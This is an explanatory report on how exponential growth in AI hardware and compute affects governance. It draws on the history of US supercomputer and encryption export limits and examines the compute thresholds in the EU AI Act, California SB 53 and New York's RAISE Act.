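# Whether exponential growth in computing hardware makes computing technology harder to govern

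## What is growing, and what it takes to control it

Computing hardware has grown exponentially more powerful since the early 1960s, doubling in power at roughly regular intervals. For much of that period, governments have tried to control who may own powerful computers and what the owners may do with them. They have licensed exports, inspected machines already delivered and, in the 2020s, begun to attach legal duties to the amount of computation that goes into an AI model. People disagree about whether the growth makes such control harder. One view is that growth puts restricted computing power in everyone's hands, because a small firm will be able to afford in ten or fifteen years a machine that only a national laboratory can afford today. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, a year-end review from a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that the best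 openly available AI models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most capable models by a year or less, partly because newer methods need less computation for the same result. The opposing view is that growth depends on a few factories and sites that a state can watch. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that a single company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. The largest data centres each draw close to a gigawatt of electricity.

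Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "growth" loosely. At least six quantities in computing grow exponentially, for different reasons and with doubling times that range from seven months to two years.

### The quantities that grow

Compute means computing power, either as an amount of hardware or as a number of operations performed. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition, and developers measure the computation used to train an AI model in FLOP. FLOP/s measures how many of these operations a chip or a whole data centre can perform per second. The usual unit for large amounts of AI hardware is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7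 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10^15 such operations per second. A site of 1.5 million H100-equivalents could perform at most 3 × 10^21 operations per second, or about 2.6 × 10^26 in a day. Real workloads achieve less because memory and the links between chips limit them.

The oldest of the growing quantities is the number of transistors on a chip. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965), then a research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, described how this number affects cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads its cost over more of them, until defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling every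 year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

It roughly did, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the 65,000-fold rise since 1959 into three factors. Larger chips contributed a factor of about 20, finer lines about 32, and cleverer circuits that wasted less of the surface about 100. Moore thought that cleverer circuits could contribute at most another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by the end of the 1970s. People now call this two-year doubling Moore's law. It is an observation about an industry, not a law of physics, but transistor counts have kept roughly to it for more than 50 years, according to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023).

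Making transistors smaller now brings less benefit than it once did. Until the early 2000s, a smaller transistor could switch faster without giving off more heat per unit of area. Then leaking current ended this, clock speeds levelled off at a few gigahertz, and designers turned to running many processors in parallel. Shrinking transistors has also become slower and more expensive as their features approach the scale of atoms, and manufacturers now keep increasing transistor counts partly by joining several pieces of silicon in one package.

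Growth in total computing capacity has not slowed in the same way because it does not depend only on shrinking transistors. Designers have also built circuits specialised for AI arithmetic and reduced the precision of the numbers they process. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput, but little room remains for further cuts because common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Buyers can also add capacity by buying more chips. The leading AI supercomputer in early 2019 had 27,648 chips, and the leading one in March 2025 had 200,000.

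Epoch AI has published two growth rates for performance per chip. Its overview of AI chips gives about 1.6 times a year since 2015. A separate Epoch AI series, which holds the number format fixed at 16 bits, gives 36% a year, a doubling every 2.3 years. Most of the gap probably comes from tensor cores, circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, which the slower series leaves out. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 could perform 1.9 × 10^13 16-bit operations per second, and the Blackwell Ultra of 2025 can perform 2.5 × 10^15 on its tensor cores, an increase of 1.7 times a year. The higher rate is therefore the better guide for AI.

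Price-performance, the computing power that one dollar of hardware buys, has risen by about 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the combined performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them in constant dollars. It rose about 6% a year until mid-2024, then nearly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Over the longer period since the early 2010s, it has grown more slowly, doubling roughly every two and a half years, so the recent figure may be high partly because its three-year window ends on a strong generation of chips.

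The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

These sales add up to the installed stock, which is all existing computing hardware weighted by performance. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were less than a year old. As long as the stock keeps tripling each year, most of it will be less than a year old.

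Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, based on the successive record-holders up to May 2026. The sample is small, and when Epoch AI varied the data by their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year around a central estimate of 3.3. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest site in November 2026, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expected no clearly larger site before the second half of 2027. Two sites of about 3.5 million H100-equivalents each, due around the start of 2028, would then bring the record back to the trend.

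Growth in the use of hardware also matters for AI law. The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than any of the hardware, because developers have also lengthened their training runs.

### Converting between growth and doubling time

If a quantity multiplies by g each year, its doubling time in years is T = ln 2 / ln g. For price-performance, g is 1.49, so T = 0.693 / 0.399, or about 1.7 years. Conversely, g = 2^(1/T), so a quantity that doubles every nine months (0.75 years) multiplies by 2^1.33, or about 2.5, each year.

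For a regulator, the time to a tenfold rise is often more useful than the doubling time, because a limit has to be well above ordinary practice when it takes effect. A tenfold rise takes about 3.3 doublings at any growth rate.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Tenfold rise | Source of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1.4× | 2 years | 6.6 years | Better chips |
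| Performance per AI chip | 1.6× | 1.5 years | 4.9 years | Better chips |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 5.8 years | Better chips |
| AI capacity sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 2.5 years | Better chips and more spending |
| Installed stock of AI chips (2025) | 3× | 8 months | 2.1 years | Better chips and more spending |
| Largest AI data centre | 3.3× | 7 months | 1.9 years | Better chips and, above all, more spending |

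### Better chips or more money

New capacity sold equals dollars spent times performance per dollar, so its growth can be split between the two causes. If capacity sold grows 2.5 times a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49 times, spending must grow about 1.7 times. That fits Epoch AI's figures, which show the largest cloud companies raising their capital spending by roughly 70% a year.

The contributions of spending and performance per dollar vary a good deal from year to year. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of chip purchases, in constant 2025 dollars, add up to about $39 billion for 2023, $120 billion for 2024 and $196 billion for 2025. Spending tripled in 2024, while performance per dollar rose by only 23%. In 2025, spending rose by 63% and performance per dollar by 91%. Higher spending therefore accounted for most of the growth in purchased computing power in 2024, but less than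 half in 2025.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 systems and found that the performance of the leading ones grew by a factor of 2.5 each year from 2019 to 2025. Each year, leading systems used 1.6 times as many chips, and the chips were 1.6 times as fast. The hardware cost of a leading system grew by a factor of 1.9 each year, and its power requirement doubled each year.

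Someone with a fixed budget gains only from improvements in price-performance, which provide about 49% more computing power each year. As far as hardware goes, restricted power spreads to ordinary buyers at that rate. Total capacity and the largest sites grow much faster, but only buyers who can also spend more every year can match that growth, and spending on that scale leaves evidence such as contracts, building sites and power lines. Spending also cannot keep growing indefinitely. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. If it stayed at that level, the capacity added each year would still grow, but only as fast as price-performance improved.

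### What a control has to do

A formal control is a binding rule on hardware or its use, such as a licence, a registration duty, an export limit or a treaty cap. To make one work, a government has to define what the rule covers, find the hardware or activity it covers, attribute it to a person or organisation, and enforce the rule against them. Growth helps or hinders a control only through its effects on these four tasks, and it can make one easier while making another harder. For example, rapid growth in the largest computing sites makes any definition based on size outdated, but also makes the sites easier to find.

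Defining what a rule covers usually means choosing a number: the speed of a chip, the capacity of a site or the FLOP that went into a model. That choice determines which of the growth rates above affects the rule. If current trends continue, the best AI chip would reach a limit set at ten times today's top performance in about five years, while the largest data centre would reach a limit set at ten times today's top capacity in about two.

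How hard it is to find the hardware depends on what the regulator has to count. In the leading systems that Pilz and colleagues studied, the number of chips grew more slowly than their total performance. A regulator who tracks individual chips therefore has more to track each year, but the workload grows more slowly than compute. A regulator who tracks only large sites has far fewer objects to watch. As a rough test of how much an outsider can see, Epoch AI used satellite images, permits and public statements to locate data centres with 5.2 million working H100-equivalents by the end of March 2026, or 26% of what manufacturers had sold through 2025. Its researchers had looked for the largest sites first and thought they were unlikely to have missed many, so most of the remaining hardware is probably in smaller sites. A government can demand sales records and customs data that a research group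 cannot, but the result suggests that watching large sites alone will not account for most of the hardware.

Attributing AI hardware to a company is difficult because the owner is often not the user. Amazon owns the New Carlisle data centre in Indiana, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses it. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI, a competitor. OpenAI also rents most of its capacity. A legal duty on hardware owners would therefore fall on different companies than a duty on those who train models. If a developer rents from several owners, none of them necessarily knows how much computing power it uses in total.

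To enforce a rule, a regulator needs something it can withhold or take away, such as an export licence, a building permit, a power connection or money through a fine. Its leverage depends on timing as well as legal reach. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and during that time the owner still needs permits, chips and electricity from others. Once a chip has crossed a border, the state that licensed its sale can do little about it unless the buyer's government helps.

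## How fixed limits went out of date: US export controls on supercomputers and encryption

A numerical limit on computer hardware stays the same until someone changes it, while ordinary machines keep improving. Suppose that the limit is L, that ordinary machines now have performance P, and that performance doubles every T years. Ordinary machines then reach the limit after t years, where

t = T × log2(L/P)

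The logarithm counts the doublings between P and L, so a limit at eight times ordinary performance lasts for three doublings.

From 1991 to 2006, US export controls on supercomputers measured performance in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, which exporters calculated from a machine's design without running any program on it. In 1997, Congress wrote a limit of 2,000 MTOPS into law for sales to countries such as China and Russia. A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II, a common processor in 1998, was rated at 408 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO). The limit was 4.9 times as high, or 2.3 doublings away. If performance had doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law, personal computers would have reached the limit after 4.6 years, in late 2002.

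They took about 18 months. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reported that by October 1999, AMD was selling a processor rated at 2,130 MTOPS and Motorola one rated at 2,469. The mistake was in the doubling time. An Intel Pentium III of October 1999 was rated at 1,710 MTOPS, 4.2 times the rating of the Pentium II. Its clock ran 2.1 times as fast, and its rating per clock cycle had exactly doubled, probably because the MTOPS formula gave higher ratings to chips with new instructions that handled several short numbers at once. MTOPS ratings therefore grew much faster than transistor counts.

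Solving the formula for L shows that a limit meant to last five years has to be 5.7 times ordinary performance if performance doubles every two years, and about 100 times if it doubles every nine months. A limit 100 times ordinary performance covers hardly any existing machine on the day it takes effect. The alternative is to set a lower limit and revise it often, as the United States tried to do.

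### The lower bound of controllability

Several limits had already gone out of date, as Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart recount in *Building on the Basics* (1995). Until the mid-1980s, almost every computer sale to a communist country needed US government approval. In January 1985 the Commerce Department exempted the first personal computers, because manufacturers around the world were making millions of small machines that nobody could track. Controls on supercomputers remained, and the United States coordinated them with Japan, its main competitor. In 1991 the two governments set the threshold for a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS. Within two years, makers of engineering workstations found that some of their products counted as supercomputers, and in February 1994 the threshold rose to 1,500 MTOPS.

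The three researchers wrote their study at Stanford University for the Commerce and Defense Departments, which wanted a better basis for the next limit. They argued that export controls on computers rest on three premises: some militarily important problems require very fast computers, some countries of concern have the skill to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make control possible. Without such features, a limit burdens the companies that obey it but does not stop anyone else.

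From this they derived a lower bound of controllability, which is the performance of the most powerful computer that governments and makers cannot track at a tolerable cost. If a country of concern can build something faster by itself, that machine sets the bound. Goodman and colleagues listed features that make a machine hard to control rather than defining "uncontrollable" precisely, because tolerable cost is a matter of judgement and some machines are merely harder to control than others. These features are small size, sale through dealers, the ability for users to add processors without the maker's help, and a price for the basic version of less than about half a million dollars, which a university department can afford. Machines are also harder to control when more of them are in use, though companies' estimates of the number at which tracking fails ranged from about 200 to several thousand.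 The researchers assumed that a model becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships, when a second-hand market has formed.

By these tests, the most powerful uncontrollable machines in mid-1995 were multiprocessor servers from Silicon Graphics and Cray, and the lower bound was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. The study forecast that the bound would rise to about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. The forecast for 1997 was fairly safe, because machines that would be two years old by then were already coming on to the market.

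Military uses set an upper bound on the limit. People who worked on weapons programmes told the researchers the smallest computer they could manage with, and their answers clustered at about 7,000 MTOPS for research and 10,000 MTOPS for operations such as battlefield surveillance. A limit above those levels would free the computers that the controls were meant to withhold. The minimum for any given task tends to fall, because better algorithms do the same work with less computation, while the lower bound of controllability rises. Eventually the lower bound passes the minimum, and export controls can no longer keep anyone from doing that task, as had already happened with the design of simple nuclear weapons. The controls could continue to serve a purpose only if new and more demanding military uses kept appearing.

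Goodman and colleagues advised the government to review the limit at least once a year. They observed that the government had tended to put off reviews until industry pressure became intense.

### From 2,000 to 190,000 MTOPS

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. The later disputes concerned tier 3, a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Without a licence, civilian buyers in tier 3 could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS, and military buyers could get computers of up to 2,000. The seller had to work out whether a buyer was civilian or military.

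An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and paid an $8.5 million fine. In the same period, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Another computer went to a military user in China. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* cites such sales as the reason Congress stepped in. The November 1997 law required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, even to a civilian buyer. If an agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Officials also had to visit every such computer after delivery, and the president had to justify any increase in the limits in a report to Congress.

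Presidents Clinton and Bush raised the licence limits for tier 3 five times between July 1999 and January 2002. *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006), a notice from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, lists the later increases.

| Announced | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 2,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 6,500 MTOPS (from January 2000) |
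| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 12,500 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 190,000 MTOPS |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | 0.75 weighted teraflops |

The military figure for February 2000 is the level at which exporters had to notify the government. In the 1999 revision, this notification level was the same as the military licence limit.

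From January 1996 to January 2002, the civilian limit rose 27-fold, a doubling every 15 months. The military limit rose 95-fold, a doubling every 11 months. At the pace of Moore's law, both would have risen only eightfold, to 56,000 and 16,000 MTOPS. The military limit's rise from 2,000 to 190,000 MTOPS overstates the effect of better hardware, because in August 2000 the government also relaxed its policy towards foreign armed forces by ending the distinction between civilian and military buyers.

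GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the limit rose nearly a thousandfold in the eight years from 1993. That figure starts from the old limit of 195 MTOPS, which the two governments had agreed on in 1991. Measured from 1991, the limit doubled about every 13 months.

The civilian limit also rose unevenly, less than doubling in the three and a half years to July 1999 and then increasing 15-fold in the next two and a half. Part of the later jump was catching up, and part came from a change in what officials regarded as an ordinary computer. Their yardstick was a machine with eight Pentium III processors in 1999 and a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors in 2002. The server had four times as many processors, each with about 3.9 times the rating, so the larger number of processors accounted for about half of the increase, counted in doublings.

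Raising the notification level in the 1997 law took longer, because an increase came into force only 180 days after the president reported it to Congress. Clinton reported an increase to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, and it came into force on 26 February 2001. By then the licence limit had been 85,000 MTOPS for five weeks.

In 2006 the government dropped MTOPS. The measure depended mostly on a processor's clock rate and did not reflect how quickly data reached the processor. It also inflated the ratings of chips that worked on short numbers, as the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explained. The new unit, the weighted teraflop, counts only operations on 64-bit numbers. It weights vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, at 0.9 and all others at 0.3. A limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops therefore allowed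 2.5 trillion operations per second in a machine built from non-vector processors.

There is no fixed rate for converting MTOPS into weighted teraflops, so the doubling-time calculation cannot be extended beyond 2002. Still, the new limit was looser in practice. Of the 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer have needed a licence, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

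### Linking many small machines

All these limits applied to single machines, so a buyer could get round them by connecting several smaller ones. If N machines, each with performance P, work together with efficiency e, their joint performance is e × N × P, and the time until ordinary hardware reaches the limit L shrinks to T × log2(L/(eNP)), where T is the doubling time. Sixteen machines at half efficiency have the joint performance of eight, so they reach the limit three doublings earlier than a single machine would, which is six years at the pace of Moore's law.

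GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that by May 1999 engineers had built computer clusters from readily available parts with ratings of up to about 70,000 MTOPS. About 20 of the fastest mass-market processors of August 2000 would have added up to 70,000 MTOPS. The civilian limit for a single machine in tier 3 countries in May 1999 was 7,000. Scientists at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, and an Indian research centre already had one. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for members of Congress, counted a cluster of ordinary workstations as a high performance computer, although export licensing applied only to the individual machines.

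A cluster's value depends on e, which varies with the task. Some problems split into pieces that machines can solve separately. In others, such as weather forecasting, each piece needs constant updates from its neighbours, so the machines spend much of their time waiting for data. Goodman and colleagues cited a test in which a cluster on an ordinary office network ran a weather model at a quarter of the speed of one Cray supercomputer processor and gained little from more than eight machines. Even with links 100 times faster, the cluster would have reached only half the Cray's speed. However, about two-thirds of the weapons research programmes they examined could run at some adequate level on clusters of uncontrollable machines.

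US agencies never agreed on whether clusters of linked computers had made the limits unworkable. In 2002 the State Department said that clusters had made high performance computers impossible to control, but a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had found that a cluster could not match a single large machine. GAO also changed its emphasis. In 2000 it cited clusters as evidence that the limits were too weak to work. In 2002 it objected to a higher limit because clusters were hard to operate, so countries of concern would gain from being able to buy complete machines. The two positions are compatible, because foreign laboratories could use clusters to get around the limits for work that splits easily, but still had good reason to want a single large machine for other work.

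### What the limits rested on

GAO's main complaint was that nobody had shown where the limits should be. In 1998 it looked for the evidence behind the Stanford study and found very little. The researchers had asserted that computers of up to 5,000 MTOPS could not be controlled, but they had not worked out what it would cost to stop such machines from leaking to countries of concern. They also had not assessed what those countries could do with the machines, although the government had asked them to. Their lead author replied that US agencies did not collect the necessary information. Officials could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when the study put the uncontrollable level at more than twice that.

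The increase of 1999 rested on the claim that computers below the new limits were "widely available" and therefore "uncontrollable". GAO pointed out that no law or regulation defined either term, so Congress could not check the claim. For example, the Defense Department said that makers would produce millions of servers with four and eight processors, but an industry forecast put sales in 2000 at fewer than 750,000, of which fewer than 200,000 would have eight processors. Eight-processor Pentium machines had only come on the market that summer, and three of the largest makers said that customers had to come back to them to add a processor. Judged by the features in the Stanford study, this evidence is mixed. Nobody can track 200,000 machines, but a maker who has to carry out every upgrade at least knows which ones have become more powerful. GAO asked the Commerce Department to define both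 terms, but the department answered that they required judgement.

From 1999 onwards, officials also based limits on products that did not yet exist. The August 2000 limit of 28,000 MTOPS was just above the performance of an eight-processor machine that makers expected to sell widely in early 2001. In December 2001, the president's report to Congress named ten companies that would be selling 32-processor Itanium servers in early 2002. When GAO contacted all ten, only Unisys was making one. Several of the others said there was neither the software nor the demand for such a powerful server. Commerce Department officials had not done their own study because, they said, the industry had made its case informally. If a limit doubles every 15 months, basing it on a forecast that expects products a year too early makes it 1.7 times too high.

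The departments had a reasonable answer to some of these criticisms. The Commerce Department argued in 1998 that it made little sense to ask whether foreign companies sold comparable machines when the whole computer market had become global. The Defense Department added in 2006 that computers last three to six years, so many already exported were becoming obsolete. GAO replied that a computer obsolete for the US government may still be useful to a weapons programme elsewhere. GAO's reports establish that the government justified its decisions badly, but not that the machines could have been controlled, since the auditors had no more data on leakage than the Stanford researchers.

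### Fewer licences and unfinished checks

The 1996 relaxation quickly cut the number of licences that the Commerce Department approved, from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in fiscal year 1997, according to GAO. Over the same period, exports of high performance computers rose from 301 to 3,330 machines, even though the 1995 count included less powerful machines. In the two years after the change, almost 96% of exports needed no licence.

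The 1997 law involved the government in these sales again but did not change the outcome of most of them. From November 1997 to August 1999, the government approved exports of 4,092 computers above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries, 1,924 of them to China. GAO estimated that only 141 of the 4,092 needed a licence because the buyer or the use might be sensitive. Seventy-nine of those 141 were for India.

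Checking computers after delivery was harder. US embassy staff made 20 visits to do so over three years in the mid-1990s, and special teams from Washington made another 19 in 1997. The new law required a visit for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS in a tier 3 country, just as ordinary computers were approaching that level. China allowed no visits before June 1998, and afterwards its government set the schedule. By January 2002, more than 700 checks in China were still outstanding, according to GAO.

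The visits that did take place proved only that a computer was where it should be. Officials from the US weapons laboratories told the auditors that it was easy to hide what a computer was doing, and the visiting officials had no training in computers. Experts could have examined the machine's internal records, but this would have been expensive, and the owner would probably have resisted. Sellers' own reports were of limited help, and one company listed the "end use" of several computers as "resale". Even if everyone obeys a fixed limit, it causes trouble once ordinary machines pass it, because there are more machines to inspect but no more inspectors.

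### Growth or trade policy

Better hardware probably made the lowest limits impossible to keep, however strict the trade policy. If the 2,000 MTOPS level had stayed in force after 1999, exporters would have had to notify the government of every ordinary personal computer with a fast processor that they sold to China, and officials would have had to visit each one.

The later increases are harder to explain this way. The Stanford study's forecast of 16,000 MTOPS by the end of the decade implies that the lower bound doubled every 2.3 years or faster. At that pace, it would have reached about 30,000 MTOPS by January 2002, close to the performance of the eight-processor machines that makers had promised for 2001. The actual limit was six times as high. Counting clusters would raise the uncontrollable level to 70,000 MTOPS or more, but that is still below the actual limit.

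No new suppliers had appeared outside the reach of the controls either. US companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market, and Japan and Germany had similar rules. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said in 1998 that the United States was helping to make these computers available abroad by exporting them and their parts.

Commercial interests also played a part in raising the limits. A 1993 government plan to promote US exports proposed raising the limit from 195 MTOPS to 2,000. The 2002 increase began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, and company representatives told the Defense Department that China was the market that mattered in the long run. Little money was at stake at the time. Tier 3 countries had bought only about 6% of the high performance computers that US companies exported in 1996 and 1997. In 2001 the Commerce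 Department received 16 licence applications for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved all but one. The companies wanted to secure a future market, and the government had come to share their view that a strong computer industry was a military asset.

The control never formally ended. In August 2026 the US Export Administration Regulations still contained rules for high performance computers, which used the 2006 measure and required security safeguards. But by 2002 the limit had risen so far that computers below it could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. The government had to keep raising the limit because hardware kept improving, and pressure from industry influenced how far it was raised.

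### Short keys

US export rules on encryption also set a fixed limit, but faster hardware affected it differently. Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key, and an eavesdropper can try every possible key until one works. A key of k bits has 2^k possible values, so each additional bit doubles the work. If the searching power a given sum of money buys doubles every T years, each additional bit protects a message for another T years. In the overtaking formula, log2(L/P) is then a number of bits.

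From 1992, US companies could export mass-market software with encryption keys of up to 40 bits after a quick review. Software with longer keys generally needed a licence that was hard to get. Inside the United States, banks and government offices used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 1977 method with 56-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a DES key has 65,536 times as many. The limit served the government's purpose as long as its intelligence agencies could try every possible 40-bit key and few others could.

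In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found a 40-bit key from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, mostly with idle workstations. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. Key search suits a cluster because each machine can test its own share of the keys without exchanging data with the rest. Goodman and colleagues had advised in 1995 that code-breaking could no longer justify a limit on supercomputers, since linked workstations were good enough for it.

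The government responded by raising the limit from the end of 1996, letting companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop products from which the authorities could recover the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. The machine used more than 1,500 custom chips to test about 90 billion keys per second, and it found the key after searching roughly a quarter of the possible values. A full search would have taken a little over nine days, and an average search half as long. Five such machines, for about $1.25 million, could have found an average key within a day. A single machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

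Two months later, the government announced that companies could export 56-bit products without the promise about key recovery. In January 2000 it dropped the limit on key length for most commercial products. After a technical review, companies could sell these products to non-government buyers in all but seven countries.

As with supercomputers, faster hardware explains why the old limits failed but not why the government abandoned numerical limits. It could have raised the limit to 64 bits and then to 80. However, foreign companies were selling strong encryption, anyone could copy the published methods, and US software makers were losing customers who did not want a product that a student could break. A longer key also requires almost no extra computing from its user. Going from 56 to 128 bits doubles the work of searching for the key 72 times, an increase that hardware improving at the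 pace of Moore's law would take 144 years to offset.

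## Whether lawmaking can keep pace, and how AI laws set their thresholds

The supercomputer limits are an example of what legal scholars call the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the law that governs it. In *The Laws of Disruption*, Larry Downes (2009) stated as a general rule that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) blamed lawmakers for writing statutes as if technology stood still, and legislatures, agencies and courts for becoming slower at revising them.

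In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a related difficulty, now called Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is young, a government could change its course cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. An early British royal commission on the motor car, for example, worried mainly about the dust that cars threw up from unsealed roads. By the time a technology's harm is plain, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

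Exponential growth shortens the time between these two stages. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows a hundredfold in less than four years, so there may be little warning of a harm that appears only at large scale. Passing laws faster would address the pacing problem but not the dilemma, because legislators would still not know what to put in them.

### Rules that do not date

Critics dispute each of the pacing argument's three assumptions: that the growth will continue, that law can change only in small steps, and that a rule has to change as often as the thing it governs.

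Exponential growth eventually slows, which gives regulators time to catch up. Airliners fly no faster than in the 1960s, and aviation law has had decades to mature. In computing, clock speeds have levelled off, and growth in spending on AI chips will have to slow. This is a good reason to expect the pacing problem to ease eventually, but it does not help a government that has to set a threshold now.

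Law also changes in sudden steps, and how fast a rule can change depends mostly on who has the authority to change it. The United States raised its civilian limit on supercomputer exports 15-fold in two and a half years once the president decided to. California's legislature passed its AI transparency law, SB 53, less than nine months after a senator introduced it, although a broader bill had failed the year before.

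The strongest reply is that most rules do not need to change. A law against fraud applies to fraud by letter, telephone or chatbot, because it defines the wrong without specifying the means. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) argued that new technology causes trouble for law in a few specific ways, such as making a rule too broad or too narrow for its purpose. Where none of these problems occurs, an old law can still work well.

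The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk", which includes any model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the technology improves, but a developer cannot tell from it, before training a model, whether the duties will apply. The Act therefore adds that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to qualify. Developers and officials can calculate in advance whether a model will cross this threshold, but the fixed number will go out of date.

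### The thresholds in force

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. No model known at the time had used that many operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but two states have since adopted the same threshold.

| Law | Training computation | Revenue test | Applies from |
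|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year for the heavier duties | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year for the heavier duties | January 2027 |

In the EU, a developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

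California places more duties on larger developers. According to the bill's text in AGORA's database of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The operations counted toward the threshold include those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

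New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The amendments replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

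The EU also amended its law in 2026. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, but it did not change the article that contains the 10^25 threshold. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the regulation in full.

### Doublings while the EU legislated

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and so no compute threshold. Negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, more than four years after the proposal.

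The table below applies the growth rates from the start of this report to both periods. Its range for price-performance uses the long-run doubling time of 2.5 years and the recent one of 1.7 years.

| Quantity | Doublings from proposal to application (April 2021 to August 2025) | Doublings from agreement on the threshold to fines (December 2023 to August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.7 to 2.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
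| Performance per AI chip | 2.9 | 1.8 |
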